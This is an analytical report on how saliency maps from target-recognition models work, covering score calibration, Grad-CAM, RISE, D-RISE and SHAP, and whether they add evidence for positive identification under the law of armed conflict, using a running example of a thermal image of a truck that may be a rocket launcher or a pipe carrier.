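# Saliency maps as evidence in the positive identification of military targets

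## What a saliency map is and where an operator would meet one

A saliency map is a picture laid over a sensor image that gives each region a value for its influence on the output of a recognition model, a trained program that takes in an image and returns a label, a location and a score. The values usually appear as a heat map, with red for strong influence and blue for weak. Researchers devised saliency maps because the neural networks used for image recognition are hard to interpret directly. Developers use the maps to compare models and to look for faults in training data.

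Armed forces now run recognition models over drone and satellite imagery to find possible targets. Before an attack, someone must reach positive identification, which is the judgement, held with reasonable certainty, that a proposed target is a lawful military target. If the display also highlights the part of a vehicle that looks like a weapon, operators who already have the model's label and score could easily take the highlighting as a further reason for that judgement. Whether it is a reason, and how strong a reason, depends first on what the highlighting measures.

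### The truck and its score

Suppose an overhead thermal image, in which brightness represents heat, shows a truck on a road with a row of long tubes on its bed. A recognition model draws a box round the truck and labels it "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.92. The truck may well be a rocket launcher, but it may also be a civilian vehicle carrying pipes, and the two can look much the same from above and without colour.

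Whoever trained the model fixed the list of labels beforehand, and the model can only choose from that list. *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI* (Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for military assets with twelve classes, including "military truck", "military artillery" and "civilian vehicle". There is no class for pipe carriers, so the detector must either give a pipe carrier one of the twelve labels or miss it.

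The score comes out of a similar piece of bookkeeping. Inside the model each class $c$ receives a raw score $S_c$, which can be any number. A common last step, the softmax function, turns the raw scores into shares, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, write it out:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Suppose the list had only three names, and the raw scores were 5.0 for "rocket launcher", 2.0 for "cargo truck" and 1.7 for "bus". The shares come to 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03. They lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as probabilities do, but they owe this to the arithmetic and to no record of how often the model is right. (Some detectors convert each raw score separately. The same caution applies to them.)

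A score works as a probability only if the model is calibrated. The usual test, given in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), is whether detections with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Many networks fail it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that the confidences of networks of its day did not match true probabilities, although those of older and smaller networks often had. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) plots scores that are too close to 0 and 1 for a network that decides whether an image contains a vehicle. Detectors also seem to be miscalibrated, even on the kind of imagery they trained on, according to a finding cited in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). On new terrain, the error can also vary with the class and size of the object, according to *Generalization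 Under Scrutiny*. So among detections that score 0.92, as the truck did, 92 in 100 might be right, or only 70. Finding out requires counting the correct detections on comparable imagery where the true answers are known.

### How a map is made

The oldest of the methods in common use relies on calculus. Simonyan and colleagues start from an easy case. If the raw score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight would tell how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but in the close neighbourhood of one particular image it behaves roughly like one, and the weights of that local approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The map value at row $i$ and column $j$ of image $I$ is then

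$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|$$

The software runs the image forward through the network to get the score, then runs one backward pass (the procedure also used in training) to get the derivative for every pixel, so the method is very quick. A bright pixel on the tubes means that a slight change in the recorded heat at that point would change the "rocket launcher" score considerably. Because the map uses the derivative's absolute value, it doesn't show whether warming that pixel would raise or lower the score. The derivative also describes only the effect of small changes, so it doesn't show what the score would be if the tubes were absent from the image.

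Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work further inside the network. Their method applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector in the last of these layers yields a feature map, a coarse grid with high values wherever its pattern occurs. One feature map might respond to parallel bright bars, another to wheels. Grad-CAM first measures how much each feature map $A^k$ bears on the class, by averaging the derivative of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of the grid:

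$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds the feature maps together with those weights and sets every negative total to zero, which is what the function ReLU does, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The resulting map has the same resolution as the feature maps, which was 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. If the input image is 224 pixels wide, a common size, each cell is 16 pixels wide. If the truck is 40 pixels long, it spans two and a half cells, and the map can hardly separate the tubes from the cab. The display smooths the grid before laying it over the image, so the overlay looks more detailed than the calculated map.

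A third family of methods needs no access to the inside of the model. The software covers part of the image, runs the model again and notes what happens to the score. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, already used this to find which parts of a scene mattered for a classification. For a region $R$ the value is simply

$$V(R) = f(I) - f(I \text{ with } R \text{ covered})$$

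where $f$ is the score. In the running example the uncovered image scores 0.92. With the tubes covered, the score falls to 0.35. With the road covered instead, it falls to 0.88. The tubes therefore get a value of 0.57 and the road one of 0.04, and the map shows a hot patch on the truck bed over a cool background.

The map also depends on what the software puts in place of the missing region. A uniform grey rectangle in a thermal image is itself an odd object, with sharp edges and a single temperature, and the model may respond to it. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of an oval patch on a plain canvas, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon.

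RISE covers the image at random many times over, instead of one region at a time. Each mask $M$ keeps some pixels and dims the rest, and the value of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average score over those masks that keep it:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\right] \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel and $N$ is the number of masks. The value is now a mean score instead of a drop in the score, so even a region that hardly matters can receive a high value. Suppose that covering both the tubes and the road leaves a score of 0.30, and that RISE tries the four possible combinations equally often. The tubes are visible in two of them, with scores of 0.92 and 0.88, and so receive 0.90. The road is visible in two, with scores of 0.92 and 0.35, and so receives 0.635. The colours on such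 a map rank the regions against one another but mean little in absolute terms. A display that stretches its colours from the lowest value to the highest will show a vivid hot spot even when those values are close together.

Detectors raise a complication that classifiers do not. They return many candidate boxes for each image, and after masking, the box nearest to the original may have shifted, shrunk or changed its label. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, adapted RISE to this case and named the result D-RISE. They describe each detection $d$ by its box $L$, its class probabilities $P$ and an "objectness" score $O$, the model's estimate that the box holds an object of any kind. The similarity between the detection to be explained, $d_t$, and a candidate $d_j$ from a masked image is a product:

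$$s(d_t,d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

IoU, intersection over union, is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. The middle term is 1 when the class probabilities point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. If a mask over half the tubes leaves a box with an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.5 and an objectness of 0.9, the product is 0.36. Each mask takes as its weight the best similarity that any candidate reaches, and the map is the weighted sum of the masks:

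$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i M_i, \qquad w_i = \max_j s(d_t,d_j)$$

Because the product combines position with class, a region can be hot because it helps fix the edges of the box rather than because it supports the label. In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, the handle of an umbrella explains why the box extends too far. The ends of the tubes on the truck could be hot for the same reason, since they mark the vehicle's edge.

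D-RISE is also slow. With 5,000 masks, it took about 70 seconds per image for one detector and 170 for another, on a graphics card that was a few years old in 2020. Newer hardware shortens this, but the model still has to run once for every mask. Grad-CAM is quicker, but when Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a single detection by YOLOv3, a widely used detector, it highlighted all the objects of similar categories in the picture. In a convoy, such a map for one truck would also mark the vehicles around it.

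### What moved the score, and what the object is

An operator can learn from any of these maps, at best, what changed this model's score for this class in this image, but needs to know what the object is and whether it may be attacked. The formulas include only the pixels, the model and its output, not the object itself. If the model treats every row of long parallel tubes on a truck bed as a launcher, covering the tubes lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.35 for both a rocket launcher and a pipe carrier, and the two maps look the same.

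An experiment on drone footage shows that a saliency map depends on the model. Hu, Tunison and colleagues (2023), in *Xaitk-Saliency*, compared the maps of two publicly available, already trained detectors for VisDrone, a set of about 10,000 aerial images, where both had found the same objects with high confidence. For pedestrians, one detector relied mostly on the head and feet and the other more on the torso. An operator would therefore have seen different highlights on the same person depending on the detector, even though the label was the same.

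A detector's saliency map can highlight areas outside the box that marks the object. In maps made by Petsiuk and colleagues, the highlights for skis fell partly on the ski poles, and those for a sink on the tap above it. In this report, a map is on-object when its strongest highlight falls on the labelled object, and off-object when it falls elsewhere. An off-object map for the truck might highlight the road or a row of similar vehicles parked nearby.

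A map's faithfulness, which is how accurately it shows what the model relied on, is easy to confuse with its plausibility, which is how right it looks to a human viewer, whether or not it is faithful.

A map can have one of these qualities without the other. In their article on RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels a picture "car" partly because of the road. A map that marks the road is then correct, but it would score badly if maps were graded by whether they fall on the car. The reverse case is more dangerous. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which is about language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. For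 the truck, the equivalent is a map that neatly marks the tubes when the model responded to the road. Researchers have several tests for faithfulness, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring it as an open problem.

### Maps in defence software

The US military helped fund these tools. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for part of the work on D-RISE through its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme, the subject of a retrospective published in 2021. The software company Kitware also took part in the programme and led the creation of its toolkit, according to Kitware's *Understanding AI with Saliency Maps* (2022). The Air Force and DARPA funded one package in that toolkit, xaitk-saliency, which is free to download. As of 2023, it offered RISE, D-RISE and a method that covers one region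 of the image at a time, along with methods for image search and game-playing programs.

Hu and colleagues name data scientists, researchers and machine-learning practitioners as the package's main users, and their defence example is about testing models. In this hypothetical case, two models learn to find aircraft in overhead imagery. One relies on wings and engines, the other on the shadow that a certain aircraft casts. Both do equally well on test images that resemble the training set, but the second fails once the shadows are gone. Saliency maps might expose the difference before anyone deploys the wrong model, though Hu and colleagues leave open whether the quality of a model's maps predicts how well it performs in new conditions. The use still makes sense, because a developer can look at hundreds of maps, notice a pattern and retrain the model. One misleading map does little harm there,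 whereas an operator looking at one truck has only one map.

A second application in the same article is closer to an operator's task. A classifier learns to tell apart two people who look alike on surveillance video, and a map then marks the regions that distinguish them, such as a shirt logo or the shoes, so that a human user can check those details and avoid a false match. If a model were trained on both launchers and pipe carriers, a map of this kind for the truck would mark whatever distinguishes the two in its training data, and the operator could check those details.

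Digital Shield, the detector that Al-Omari and colleagues describe, shows the operator explanations. It searches aerial imagery at 35 frames a second and computes an explanation only on demand, to avoid slowing the search. It uses SHAP, which applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among partners. SHAP assigns each region of the image the average change in the output when that region is added to the others, over all combinations of them. With the numbers used above for RISE, revealing the tubes raises the score from 0.30 to 0.88 when the road is hidden and from 0.35 to 0.92 when the road is visible, so the tubes are assigned the average of 0.58 and 0.57, or 0.575. The road is assigned 0.045. The two shares add up to the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.92.

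Digital Shield shows an explanation if the detection belongs to a high-priority class, such as weapons, artillery or tanks, if its score falls in an uncertain band, for which the article suggests 0.4 to 0.6, or if the operator asks for one. The truck's score of 0.92 is well outside that band, but a map would still appear automatically if the model classified it as artillery. "Military truck" is not among the article's examples of high-priority classes, so a confident mistake with that label would bring up no map unless someone asked for one.

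Al-Omari and colleagues write that detectors often mistake shadows for trucks in bright desert scenes, and that these explanations could let an operator check whether a detection depends on the chassis and dismiss it if it does not. They also expect the explanations to increase confidence in telling hostile vehicles from friendly ones. They did not test any of this with operators. They treat the effect on users as outside the article's scope and leave it to future studies to find out whether explanations change the accuracy and speed of decisions and the confidence behind them. The article's illustration is also weak evidence, because the text presents the picture as a case where the SHAP values fall on meaningful parts of the object, while the caption describes military aircraft with boxes and confidence scores.

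Digital Shield is a research prototype. The system American operators use is the Maven Smart System, the Defense Department's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. Palantir is its prime software integrator. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the system has a graphical interface and draws on many data feeds, including one from automatic target recognition. CSIS reports more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and infers that the number later reached roughly 80,000. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* recounts how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

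Public accounts of its display mostly describe detections and approvals. In a 2020 exercise described in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a program scanned satellite pictures, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice. After they confirmed it, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The platform now flags enemy vehicles, facilities and weapons stocks, and soldiers give final approval for the use of weapons, according to Newsbeast's *Πόλεμος με τη συμμετοχή της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, which cites Reuters. US forces used it in the 2026 strikes on Iran, according to Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026).

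The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated Maven in a video that Palantir posted in March 2026. Lyngaas, writing for CNN in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the software identifies possible targets and moves them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. This had previously required moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Lyngaas does not mention saliency maps. Maven may still be able to produce them, since a news report need not cover every feature, but nothing in his account suggests that users see one when they decide whether a detection is a target.

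## What positive identification requires

A force's orders to its own members and the law of armed conflict both govern the step from detecting something to targeting it. The phrase "positive identification" comes from the orders. American commanders adopted it as a practical way to make troops apply the law, which limits what they may attack and requires them to check beforehand.

### The definition in orders and doctrine

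Shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US headquarters for land forces issued its soldiers and marines a card that required positive identification before they attacked enemy forces. The card, reprinted in Human Rights Watch's *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq*, defines positive identification as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". Troops who could not reach that certainty had to contact the next higher commander for a decision.

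The card condensed the rules of engagement, the directives that tell troops when and how they may use force. According to *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), commanders base these directives on policy and mission needs as well as law, so they can be stricter than the law. The chapter also explains why identification matters so much in a war between armies. Once the proper US authority has declared an enemy force hostile, troops may attack its members because they belong to that force, without waiting for a hostile act. A soldier in Iraq who had correctly identified an enemy rocket launcher could attack it without first seeing the crew prepare to fire. If the vehicle was a pipe carrier, that permission did not apply, and only self-defence could have justified shooting at it.

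*Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) traces the US standard of positive identification for ground combat to the start of operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. Pilots in the Gulf War of 1990–91 already had orders not to release a weapon unless they could positively identify the target. Schmitt and Schauss dislike the word "positive" because it suggests a fixed threshold that the law does not contain. They also object that rules of engagement often use "positive identification" for policy requirements that go beyond the law. Governments can set such requirements as high as they like. In 2013, for example, the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, both about the target and that non-combatants would not be harmed.

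NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines positive identification as recognition that comes from observing and analysing a target's characteristics. The means it lists include visual recognition; electronic support systems, which pick up an object's radio and radar emissions; and identification friend or foe, in which friendly forces answer a coded query. The recognition provides "reasonable certainty" that the entity is a valid military objective, and it has two components, function and location. If the target is a truck, function concerns what the truck does for the enemy, and location matters because the truck the operator has recognised must also be the one at the coordinates the weapon receives.

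Recognition software works on narrower tasks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, the 2018 US targeting doctrine, lists detection, location, identification and classification of a target separately. A model detects an object when it draws a box round the truck, and classifies it when it adds the label "rocket launcher". A better model or an experienced analyst might name the type, for example BM-21 Grad, a Soviet-designed launcher with 40 tubes on a truck chassis. Sensor engineers often call this last step "identification", which is confusing because even a correct type name falls short of positive identification. Russia and Ukraine both use the BM-21, so the name alone does not show whose launcher it is.

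The word "target" can also mislead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use it for anything that performs a function for the adversary and that planners are considering for possible action. NATO warns its staffs that calling something a target does not mean they may lawfully attack it. They still have to assess whether an attack would be legal, including whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate to the military advantage. An operator who has positively identified a launcher may therefore still have to hold fire because of civilians nearby.

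### The treaty rules

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilian objects from military objectives and to direct their operations only against military objectives.

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it passes two tests. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object's nature is what it inherently is, as with a tank. Its use is how it is being used now, and its purpose is how someone intends to use it later.

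Schmitt and Schauss give an example of uncertainty in each test. In the example for contribution to military action, an attacker using infrared sensors or night-vision goggles must judge whether the image shows a military or a civilian vehicle, the same problem as with the truck. The example for advantage is a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross in future. The bridge is easy to recognise, but destroying it may have no meaningful effect on what the enemy can do.

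Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the objective is a military one and has no special protection, such as that given to medical units. In NATO's doctrine, "feasible" means practically possible in all the circumstances, given the information reasonably available. The 1987 commentary on the Protocol by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), quoted in Voss (2025), *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, gives more detail on method. According to the commentary, commanders usually have no personal knowledge of the objective and depend on information from others, so their evaluation of that information must include "a serious check of its accuracy". In cases of doubt, "even if there is only slight doubt", they must ask for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance.

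The commentary does not bind states, though lawyers rely on it heavily. Its "slight doubt" is the point at which a commander should look again, which may come long before the doubt is serious enough to forbid the attack. Voss, a US Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, accepts that circumstances can rule out gathering more information, and the commander must then decide what is reasonable given the intelligence available. If the truck is parked and a second drone is ten minutes away, the duty to verify probably requires the operator to wait for the drone, but it may not if rockets are already landing on friendly troops.

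Two further provisions apply when doubt remains. Under Article 50(1), a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52(3) covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a house, a school or a place of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

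Article 52(3) is worded for an attacker who knows what an object is and doubts only how the enemy is using it, but the operator does not yet know whether the truck is a civilian object at all. Schmitt and Schauss nevertheless find it self-evident that doubt can also prevent attacks on other objects of uncertain status. In any case, the driver comes under Article 50(1), because if the truck may be a pipe carrier, the driver may well be a civilian.

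### Who is bound, and where the United States differs

Most states have joined the Protocol, including every NATO member except the United States and Turkey, but some added statements when they joined. Britain and France declared that the presumption of civilian status does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. Under the British military manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is still "substantial" after the commander has assessed the information from all sources. Schmitt and Schauss point out that, because of the caveats about troops and the military situation, whether a doubt is substantial depends partly on military factors.

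The United States generally accepts the Protocol's targeting rules, including the duty to distinguish and the definition of a military objective, as customary law. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. But the United States disagrees with the rules on doubt. In a reservation to the 2021 NATO doctrine, it stated that customary law contains no legal presumption of civilian status for persons or objects, and that such a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. The Defense Department said the same in the 2016 edition of its Law of War Manual, a position that Schmitt and Schauss consider wrong. A group of experts who restated the law for cyber operations considered the presumption customary for persons but could not agree about objects.

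The Defense Department's manual sets the legal standard for all American forces. The U.S. Army states in its handbook on land warfare that the manual prevails if the two conflict. Instead of a presumption, the manual's 2016 edition required decision-makers to act "in good faith based on the information available to them" and in light of the circumstances at the time. They could not attack on merely hypothetical or speculative grounds.

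Good faith requires honesty. A commentary by Bothe, Partsch and Solf, who took part in negotiating the Protocol, describes the rule on doubt as a duty to act honestly on the available information rather than on speculation. Honesty alone would excuse an operator who sincerely believed that every truck with tubes was a launcher, so most accounts also require reasonableness. An expert manual on air and missile warfare considers what degree of doubt would make a reasonable attacker hold back in the same or similar circumstances.

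In July 2023 the Defense Department revised its manual, bringing it closer to the Protocol. Commanders must now presume that the law protects persons and objects from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. For the truck, an operator needs information that points to a launcher, and a lack of signs that it is civilian is not enough. The presumption does not specify how strong that information must be.

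### Why there is no fixed percentage

None of these texts defines reasonable certainty numerically. The negotiators of the 1970s considered and rejected more exact wording. Australia proposed presuming a person to be a civilian "until his status is otherwise established". Belgium and Britain wanted the presumption to last until there were reasonable grounds for supposing that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The final text refers only to "doubt" and does not specify how much.

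A single number would also have to apply to very different situations. In the ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities, the lawyer Nils Melzer writes that an attacker must take into account the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a mistaken decision would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people and objects. He rejects a comparison with the strict standard of criminal trials and writes that targeting decisions must reflect "the level of certainty that can reasonably be achieved in the circumstances".

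A court can take months, hear both sides and acquit if the evidence is insufficient, and the accused usually poses no immediate danger to anyone in the room. A commander who waits, by contrast, may lose soldiers. But Melzer's formula requires more certainty when more is reasonably achievable, such as when a drone can circle over a parked truck for an hour.

A rule requiring 90% certainty would also be hard to apply in practice, because operators have no instrument that shows the probability that a truck is a launcher. A model's score of 0.92 can be read as a 92% probability only if the model is calibrated, but the rule would encourage operators to read it that way regardless.

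Schmitt and Schauss go further than Melzer and let the required certainty vary with the value of the target. They express the idea as an inequality:

$$V_{DE}\cdot P_{DE} > V_{UH}\cdot P_{UH}$$

On the left is the value of the effect that the attacker wants, multiplied by the probability of achieving it. On the right is the value of the harm to civilians or civilian objects if the attacker has misidentified the target, multiplied by the probability of that harm. They then break the probabilities down:

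$$P_{DE} = P_{TI}\cdot P_{KD}\cdot N_{KD}, \qquad P_{UH} = P_{TM}\cdot P_{KD}$$

$P_{TI}$ is the probability that the identification is correct and $P_{TM}$ the probability that it is mistaken. $P_{KD}$ is the probability that the strike kills or destroys what it hits, and $N_{KD}$ is how far the destruction brings about the intended effect. Killing an insurgent leader, for example, may do little to disrupt a group that can replace him within days.

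Applied to the truck, the inequality becomes simple. Suppose that a strike would destroy a launcher and a pipe carrier equally surely, and that destroying a launcher would certainly have the desired effect, so that $N_{KD}$ is 1. If $p$ is the probability that the truck is a launcher, $P_{TM}$ is $1-p$, and the condition reduces to

$$p > \frac{V_{UH}}{V_{DE}+V_{UH}}$$

If the benefit of destroying the launcher equals the harm of mistakenly destroying a pipe carrier and killing its driver, $p$ must exceed 0.5. If the benefit is only a quarter of the harm, because the launcher has no rockets left and the front has moved on, $p$ must exceed 0.8. If the benefit is four times the harm, because the launcher is about to fire on a crowded camp, $p$ only has to exceed 0.2.

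Schmitt and Schauss regard the values as impossible to calculate and warn against using the formulas mechanically. They offer the inequality as a way of thinking about the decision. Even so, under their reasoning, the attacker in the last case could lawfully destroy a truck that was four times as likely to be a pipe carrier as a launcher.

The legal scholar Adil Haque, who sets a minimum of reasonable belief that no target's value can lower, would not allow this. The evidence that a person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must be weighty or reliable enough to justify forming a belief instead of suspending judgement. Above this minimum, Haque too lets the standard vary with the stakes. He sets the minimum because he thinks killing an innocent person is morally worse than failing to stop a dangerous one. He developed this argument for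 people, but if applied to the truck, it would rule out an attack at 0.2. It might also rule one out at a much higher figure if that figure came from a single blurred image.

Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque brings in ideas from outside the law, while their own balance between military necessity and humanity is already part of it. The rule of proportionality, for instance, tolerates more civilian harm when the expected advantage is greater. They also accept a minimum, since nobody disputes that speculation is too little, but it is a low one. A one-in-five chance based on solid information is not speculation, yet it still means that the truck is probably civilian. The analogy with proportionality is also weak here, because that rule weighs harm to bystanders against the advantage of striking a military objective, and the operator does not know whether the truck is one. Haque's minimum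 therefore seems the better reading of "reasonable certainty" as soldiers would ordinarily understand it, although no treaty text settles the matter.

Another scholar, Geoffrey Corn, proposes borrowing levels of proof from American law on police searches and applying a different one to each kind of target. Enemy military equipment would require only reasonable suspicion, objects normally in civilian use would require probable cause, and civilians taking part in hostilities would require a preponderance of the evidence. This works well when the target's category is clear, but it is circular for the truck, because the operator would have to know whether the truck is military equipment to choose the level of proof for deciding whether it is.

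### What the object is, and whether it is a lawful target now

"Reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate" combines two questions that need different evidence. The type question is what the object is. The status question is whether its nature or use makes it a lawful target at this moment. Voss gives an example of the type question when she asks whether an image shows a missile support vehicle or a large civilian van. She also notes that imagery cannot show what is inside an object or the precise reasons for a movement. Status often depends on these facts.

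Identifying an object as a tank settles most of what an attacker needs to know, because a tank is military by nature, whatever it is doing at the time. The attacker still has to establish that it belongs to the enemy and that destroying it offers a definite advantage. A burnt-out tank, for example, is still recognisable as a tank, but hitting it again normally gains nothing.

The truck is a harder case. Suppose it is a pipe carrier after all, but enemy soldiers have hidden rockets among the pipes to take them to a firing position. It is a civilian vehicle by type, and a sharper image of the chassis would only confirm this. Its present use still makes it a military objective, provided destroying it offers a definite advantage. Once the soldiers have unloaded the rockets, the truck regains its protection unless they intend to use it for another load. While it is a lawful target, an operator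 who trusted the correct label, "civilian vehicle", would let it pass, and one who trusted the false label, "rocket launcher", would strike it for a false reason.

Correctly identifying a vehicle's type does not settle its legal status. A military ambulance may have the same chassis and colour as the army's supply trucks and travel in the same convoy, so a model that labels it "military truck" has the type right. The law still protects the ambulance as long as its crew use it only for medical work, but the red cross on its roof may not show in a thermal image, which records heat rather than paint.

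An object can still look like a military type long after its status has changed. For example, an army might build a base with barracks, a perimeter wall and a watchtower, then move out, and the local authority might turn the barracks into classrooms. From above, the compound still looks like a base, and a model trained on bases would probably classify it as one. Under Article 52(3), schools are among the objects that an attacker must presume to be civilian in case of doubt, but that presumption only helps if someone knows or finds out that the building is now a school.

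If soldiers came back and stored weapons in one wing while lessons continued, even lawyers would disagree about whether the school kept its protection. Under the 2021 NATO doctrine, an attacker needs intelligence that the protected function has ceased, so a hospital that houses a command post but still treats patients keeps its protection. The United States entered a reservation because, it argued, this rule would let an enemy shield a military objective by placing it in a working hospital. In the American view, an object either is a military objective or is not, and military use removes its protected status. The attacker would still have to count the children in the other classrooms when judging proportionality.

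A saliency map can help with the type question at most, because it relates to the model's label, and the labels of recognition models are types. Some labels, such as "military truck" and "civilian vehicle", seem to describe status, but the model assigns them by appearance and would assign the same one before and after soldiers loaded rockets among the pipes. A highlight on the tubes may help explain the label "rocket launcher", but it cannot show what the tubes contain or who owns the truck. With the ambulance, a highlight on the chassis would support a label that is correct but irrelevant to the vehicle's status. With the school, a highlight on the watchtower, which is a real feature of the building, would make the label "military base" look well founded.

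A saliency map adds little even when military use is visible. If an image shows men lifting rockets onto a truck, a highlight could draw the operator's eye to them, but the men and the rockets are the evidence of use, and the operator can see them without the overlay. The map would add only that those pixels affected the score. Training a model on labels of status, such as "lawful target", would not help much either. Two images of a barracks that became a school, one from the army's last year there and one from the school's first, could be almost identical, and the model would have to give them opposite labels.

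## How much a highlight can add to what the image already shows

Suppose an operator has a thermal image of a truck and the label "rocket launcher", then switches on the saliency map and sees the tubes highlighted. By a theorem of information theory, an operator who read images perfectly would learn nothing new about the truck from the map. Real operators read images imperfectly and may learn something from it, but a highlight on the tubes still does very little to confirm the label. A highlight in the wrong place is more useful, as a warning.

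### The argument from no new information

The software computes the saliency map only from the image and the model, and a computation cannot add information about the world to the data it starts from. The operator already has the image and the label, so the map is not new evidence about the target.

The claim about what goes into a map is nearly true of every method described earlier. RISE also needs random numbers for its masks, but they are unrelated to the truck. Some versions of SHAP compare the image with a set of other images. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used 50 other X-rays for this. A set of images of other trucks would not depend on what this truck is either.

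Information theorists call the claim about computation the data processing inequality. It uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $T$ stand for what the truck is, $X$ for the image and $Z$ for the map. The truck affects the map only by way of the image, and in any such chain

$$I(T;Z)\le I(T;X)$$

A highlight may help a person read an image, but it adds nothing to what the image shows, just as a police officer who underlines a sentence in a witness's statement adds nothing to what the witness saw. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, says that processing can also make calculations feasible, reduce noise and improve a display, but that "the one thing it can't do is create information out of thin air."

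Taken alone, the inequality shows only that the map carries no more than the image. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove the stronger claim that it adds nothing to the image. They imagine a decision-maker who knows how often every combination of image, prediction, explanation and true state occurs, and who always picks the action with the best expected result. If $R$ is the result this ideal agent can expect from the information in the subscript, and $\hat Y$ is the model's prediction, then

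$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z}=R_{X,\hat Y}$$

The proof works because the image and the prediction determine the explanation, so the ideal agent could have worked out the explanation on its own.

In one common type of network the tie is closer still. Such a network averages each feature map over the whole image and adds up the averages with fixed weights. Chapagai and colleagues point out that the cells of its class map, before Grad-CAM sets the negative ones to zero, then add up to

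$$\sum_{i,j} M_{ij} = HW\,(S_c-b_c)$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid, $S_c$ is the raw score for the class and $b_c$ is a constant. The map takes the quantity behind the score and spreads it over the picture. It still shows where the support for the label lies, which the score alone does not.

### What an operator misses in the image

The weak point of this argument is its premise that the operator already has all the information in the image. By the same reasoning, the label would add nothing, since the model computes it from the image too. Guo and colleagues accept that an ideal agent with the whole image gains nothing from the prediction. Yet armies run recognition models over their imagery because analysts are short of time and overlook things. If a label can be useful to these analysts, the theorem alone can't prove that a map is useless to them.

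*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives this reply a mathematical form. Its measure of information accounts for what an observer can compute, and under this measure computation can create usable information. For example, a large number determines its prime factors, so a list of them adds no information in the ordinary sense, but the list would still be useful to someone without a computer.

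A map could therefore help an operator by drawing attention to something they had missed. Suppose it highlights a faint warm shape behind the cab, and the operator zooms in and recognises a jack that steadies a launcher when it fires. The evidence is the jack rather than the highlight, as in the earlier case of men loading rockets. A highlight on the tubes helps less, because the operator had already noticed them.

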